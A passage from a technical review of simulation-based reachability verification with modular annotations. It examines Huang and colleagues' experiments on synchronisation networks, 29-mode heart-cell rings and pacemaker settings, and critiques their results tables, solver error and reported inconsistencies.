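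Modules must also influence one another only through continuous variables. One cell's voltage can push another cell towards its threshold, but no module can make another jump at the same instant. If two symmetrically placed cells reach their thresholds together, the model allows either to jump first. This strictly violates determinism, but the order makes no difference if each jump changes only the cell's own mode.

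Two further assumptions ensure that the algorithm finishes. The first, called an average dwell time condition, limits how often the network can switch. There must be constants N and τₐ such that no trajectory of duration d contains more than N + d/τₐ switches. This rules out infinitely many switches in a finite time, which happen in an idealised bouncing ball as its bounces get shorter and shorter. The second is the robustness condition described earlier, that small changes to the model must not alter the answer.

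Robustness matters most when a trajectory just touches a threshold. If a cell's voltage peaks at exactly 0.3, even a tiny ball around its initial state can contain some trajectories that switch and others that don't. Refinement never separates them, so the algorithm has to follow both branches. It still finishes if both are safe with some margin, but if only one is safe, an arbitrarily small change to the equations could change the answer, and the algorithm may keep refining forever.

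## What the experiments found

In their first experiments, which they called preliminary, Huang and Mitra tested the method on linear synchronisation networks, a nonlinear network labelled "WT", and a pair of robots. Each module in the synchronisation networks has four variables and exchanges signals with its neighbours until all the modules follow a common solution. "WT" is probably the water-tank network that Huang describes in his thesis, in which each module tracks the water levels in a group of tanks fed by other tanks. In the thesis, Huang also tests networks with delayed signals, including rings of heart cells with two variables each. The runs in the thesis cover 20 seconds of model time and used an ordinary desktop processor.

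| Network | Variables | Modules | Balls in the cover | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear synchronisation | 16 | 4 | 128 | 129.2 |
| Linear synchronisation | 24 | 6 | 128 | 135.1 |
| Linear synchronisation, delayed | 16 | 4 | 64 | 103.1 |
| Linear synchronisation, delayed | 16 | 4 | 128 | 205.8 |
| Heart cells, delayed | 6 | 3 | 16 | 22.0 |
| Heart cells, delayed | 16 | 8 | 24 | 42.5 |
| "WT", nonlinear | 30 | 6 | 128 | 140.0 |
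| Robots | 6 | 2 | 216 | 166.8 |

The running time depends much more on the number of balls than on the number of variables. Going from 16 to 24 variables with the same 128 balls added less than 5% to the running time, while doubling the number of balls for the delayed network doubled it. Delayed equations also take longer to solve, by about 60% in the 16-variable case.

The linear networks are an easy test because, without delays, a standard matrix computation gives an exact bound for all 24 variables at once, with no need for modular annotations. The nonlinear networks are better evidence that the method is useful.

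Huang also varied the coupling between two linear modules. The tubes widened quickly as he strengthened the coupling, but a longer delay had less effect.

### How the tests kept the cover small

Even with modular annotations, halving the radius of one ball in all 24 dimensions replaces it with 2²⁴ balls, about 16.8 million. Checking them at roughly one second per ball, as in the 24-variable test, would take more than six months.

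The tests used far fewer balls. Halving seven of the 24 dimensions once and leaving the other seventeen whole would give 2⁷, or 128. The robots' 216 balls would fit six intervals in each of three dimensions. Whatever the exact division was, the initial sets must have been narrow in most directions compared with the precision that the proofs needed. A network with many variables can therefore take little computation to verify if only a few of them start out uncertain.

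### Rings of cells with 29 modes

The heart-cell study is a harder test because the cells are nonlinear and switch modes. Huang and colleagues started from the minimal ventricular model, which describes a patch of human heart muscle by its voltage x₁ and three gate variables, x₂, x₃ and x₄, that control the flow of ions. Some currents in the original model switch on or off abruptly at certain voltages. The researchers replaced these steps with series of ramps, which produced the 29 modes, each covering a range of voltages. In one mode the equations are

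ẋ₁ = −0.935x₁ + 12.70x₂ − 8.0193x₁x₂ + 0.529x₃x₄ + 0.87 + st

ẋ₂ = −0.689x₂

ẋ₃ = −0.0025x₃

ẋ₄ = 0.0293x₁ − 0.0625x₄ + 0.0142

where st is the pacemaker's stimulus. The equations multiply different variables together but never square one, which keeps their Jacobians simple.

Real tissue is continuous, so the researchers divided a ring of it into cells of length Δ. Each cell's voltage equation gains the term D(x_left − 2x₁ + x_right)/Δ², where x_left and x_right are the neighbours' voltages and D measures how readily voltage spreads. This introduces an error proportional to Δ². The tubes don't account for this error or the one from the ramps, so a proof applies to the simplified network and not directly to the tissue model behind it.

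In the runs below, one cell receives a 5 ms pulse every 600 ms, and the invariant is that no cell's voltage exceeds the threshold within 1,200 ms.

| Cells | Variables | Threshold | Simulations | Refinements | Time (s) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 1.65 | 16 | 0 | 103.8 | safe |
| 3 | 12 | 1.55 | 17 | 1 | 110.6 | safe |
| 3 | 12 | 1.5 | | | 9.0 | violated |
| 5 | 20 | 2.0 | 3 | 0 | 208.0 | safe |
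| 5 | 20 | 1.65 | 5 | 1 | 281.6 | safe |
| 5, larger initial set | 20 | 1.65 | 170 | 125 | 945.0 | safe |
| 5 | 20 | 1.5 | | | 63.4 | violated |
| 8 | 32 | 2.0 | 3 | 0 | 240.1 | safe |
| 8 | 32 | 1.65 | 73 | 9 | 2,376.5 | safe |
| 8 | 32 | 1.5 | | | 119.7 | violated |

Violations are quick to find because one simulation that crosses the threshold is enough. Proofs take longer as the threshold approaches the peak voltage. For eight cells, they take four minutes at a threshold of 2.0 and forty minutes at 1.65. Huang writes in the thesis that the implementation verifies networks of up to eight cells in a couple of minutes, which is true of finding the violation but not of the proof at 1.65.

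Eight cells have 29⁸, or about 500 billion, possible combinations of modes. The talk slides by Huang and colleagues give 5.0 × 10¹⁰, which is ten times too low. The simulations reach only a tiny fraction of these combinations. If each cell goes up through all its modes and back down once per beat, the eight cells together switch about 900 times in two beats, so 73 simulations reach at most about 65,000 combinations.

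Each cell's initial interval was only 0.0002 mV wide (±0.0001 mV), a thousandth of the width of the 0.2 voltage interval for the two-variable cell at the start of this reference. Huang and colleagues give the same ±0.0001 mV for the five-cell run that they describe as more uncertain, so one of the two figures must be a misprint. Either way, enlarging the initial set raised the number of simulations from 5 to 170.

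With so little initial uncertainty, even a loose bound can succeed. The three-cell ring exceeds 1.5 but stays below 1.55, so the tube around its peak had to have a radius of less than 0.05, which is 500 times the initial uncertainty. At a threshold of 2.0, the radius could have been almost 5,000 times as large.

The simulation counts also suggest that the prototype did not refine its cover in every dimension. One refinement raised the count for the three-cell ring from 16 simulations to 17, but halving a ball's radius in all twelve dimensions would have produced 4,096 balls, or eight if only the three voltages were uncertain. The prototype may have split balls in only a few directions, or it may have started with a ball larger than the initial set, so that one smaller ball could still cover the set.

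### The simpler cells

Huang and colleagues ran the same kind of test on FitzHugh-Nagumo cells, the single-mode type that includes the two-variable cell at the start of this reference. The initial uncertainty was ±0.01 mV, a hundred times larger than for the 29-mode cells.

At a threshold of 1.5, one simulation was enough to prove a ring of three cells safe in 1.5 seconds and a ring of eight in 1.8 seconds. At a threshold of 1.0, the proofs took 20.4 and 33.5 seconds. The tool found in 1.1 seconds that a five-cell ring violated the threshold of 1.0. The length of these runs in model time is unclear because the paper gives 10,000 ms in its text and 1,200 ms in the caption to the results.

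The researchers describe these runs as two orders of magnitude faster than those with 29-mode cells, even for the same number of simulations. For eight cells at the loosest thresholds, the ratio is about 130, but the slower run used three simulations and the faster run used one. With 16 simulations each, the two kinds of three-cell ring took 103.8 and 20.4 seconds, a factor of about five.

### Long and short beats

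In alternans, long and short beats alternate, which can lead to dangerous arrhythmias. It arises because a heart cell needs time to recover. Abbas, Jang and Mangharam (2017), in *Nonlinear Hybrid Automata Model of Excitable Cardiac Tissue*, describe this with a restitution curve, which gives the length of a beat as a function of the rest before it.

If one beat lasts 10 ms too long and the pacing period is fixed, the next rest is 10 ms too short, which shortens the following beat. If the curve's slope is less than one at that point, the beat shortens by less than 10 ms and the disturbance dies out. If the slope is greater than one, the beat shortens by more than 10 ms, the next beat is too long by even more, and the alternation grows. Faster pacing leaves less rest and can push the cell onto the steep part of the curve.

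Huang and colleagues plotted reach sets for two pacing periods. The beats all had the same length with a pulse every 1,000 ms, but alternated between long and short, a pattern called alternans, with a pulse every 600 ms. An ordinary simulation can also show this difference, but the computed reach set at 1,000 ms covers every trajectory from the initial set, so the researchers can prove the absence of alternans over a bounded time. At 600 ms, the computed reach set can only identify initial states from which alternans may arise, because it may contain behaviour that the cells never produce. In their talk slides, the researchers also mention rare cases in which the reach set varied greatly and irregularly from one cycle to the next.

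### Choosing a pacemaker's settings

A later application, described in *Simulation-based Verification of Cardiac Pacemakers with Guaranteed Coverage* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2015), had the more practical goal of finding ranges of pacemaker settings that satisfy timing requirements. A related poster, *Automatic Safety Verification of Implantable Medical Devices* (Huang, Fan and colleagues), gives a model and some results. In the model, the atrium and ventricle are oscillators with four phases each, and they send each other pulses with uncertain delays. The pacemaker monitors the interval between pulses and stimulates the heart according to a design parameter called LRI. The heart rate must always stay within an acceptable range.

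| LRI | Delay 1 | Delay 2 | Simulations | Time (s) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51–53 | 50–51 | 48–49 | 6 | 5.7 | safe |
| 49–51 | 45–46 | 51–52 | 14 | 21 | safe |
| 49–51 | 49–51 | 51–52 | 27 | 76.2 | violated |
| 43–46 | 41–44 | 39–42 | 24 | 40.6 | safe |

The two middle rows differ only in the first delay. Raising it from 45–46 to 49–51 makes the design unsafe, though not necessarily at every setting in that range.

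The poster describes the pacemaker as stimulating the heart when the interval is shorter than LRI. This is probably a slip, because in real pacemakers LRI is the lower rate interval, the longest gap the device allows before it stimulates.

These proofs cover a useful amount of uncertainty. An LRI range of 49–51 spans about 4%, while the initial voltages in the 29-mode rings span about 0.01% of the threshold. Only three parameters vary in the table, so a wide range doesn't require a very large cover.

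### Comparison with other tools

Huang and colleagues compared their prototype with S-TaLiRo, a tool that looks for counterexamples by sampling and stochastic optimisation. S-TaLiRo cannot prove safety, so the comparison used three-cell rings in which both tools found a violation.

| Time horizon (ms) | S-TaLiRo (s) | Prototype (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24.2 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 27.4 | 9.3 |
| 10,000 | 55.5 | 62.9 |

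The researchers write that S-TaLiRo was faster on average at short horizons, which contradicts the figures in this table. The table is more likely to be right than the text. The main results list 9.0 seconds for the prototype to find a violation in a three-cell ring over 1,200 ms, which is close to the 9.3 seconds in this table and far from the 27.4 seconds it would show if the two columns were swapped to match the text.

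The comparison does not measure how quickly the prototype proves safety. The researchers postponed comparisons with Breach and Flow* until those tools could handle their type of Simulink model. The heart-cell study therefore does not show whether modular annotations work better than other ways of computing reach sets, including those in newer tools.

Abbas and colleagues proposed a larger network of heart cells as a benchmark, a grid in which each cell has seven modes and two continuous variables. Simulating six seconds of an eight-by-eight grid took an average of 2,252 seconds. The hardest five-cell run needed 170 simulations, and a proof that needed as many for the grid would take more than four days for the simulations alone. Abbas and colleagues expected tools that search for counterexamples, such as S-TaLiRo and Breach, to be important for testing such models.

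### The gap between the theory and the software

The soundness theorem requires validated simulations, but the heart-cell study used ode45, a standard solver in Simulink. This solver estimates its error at each step and uses the estimate to adjust the step size, but it does not guarantee a bound on that error.

These initial sets are so small that the solver's error can matter more than the initial uncertainty. By default, ode45 accepts an estimated relative error of 0.001 per step. At a voltage of 1.5, that allows an error of 0.0015, fifteen times the stated initial uncertainty. The actual error may be much smaller, and a user can tighten the tolerance, but Huang and colleagues do not report the tolerance they used.

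Another risk is that the simulation misses a mode switch. It would then follow the wrong equations, and the tube would surround the wrong trajectory. When Abbas and colleagues ran ode45 on their grid, neighbouring cells in mostly uniform tissue switched almost simultaneously. The software sometimes detected one switch twice, and sometimes treated a real switch as a duplicate and missed it. Abbas and colleagues therefore recommended verified integrators. Their model differs from the rings, but the rings also consist of identical, coupled cells, so the same problem could occur there.

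The annotations in the heart-cell paper also required some manual work, although its abstract describes them as automatically computed. The researchers derived the Jacobians for all 29 modes by hand, then used the loose coupling between the variables to find a formula that bounds the largest eigenvalue.

Anyone repeating the calculation also has to be careful with units, because the effect of the ½ that the published recipe adds to the growth rate depends on the unit of time. The rates in the equations above are per millisecond. In that unit, the ½ alone would widen the tube by a factor of e⁶⁰⁰ over 1,200 ms, and none of the proofs could succeed. If time is in seconds, the factor is only about 1.8. Leaving out the ½ avoids the problem.

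Huang acknowledges in his thesis that the experiments assume Matlab's solver meets the required error bounds, though it may not. He suggests either constructing guaranteed boxes from the sampled points or switching to a validated solver such as CAPD, which C2E2 already uses.
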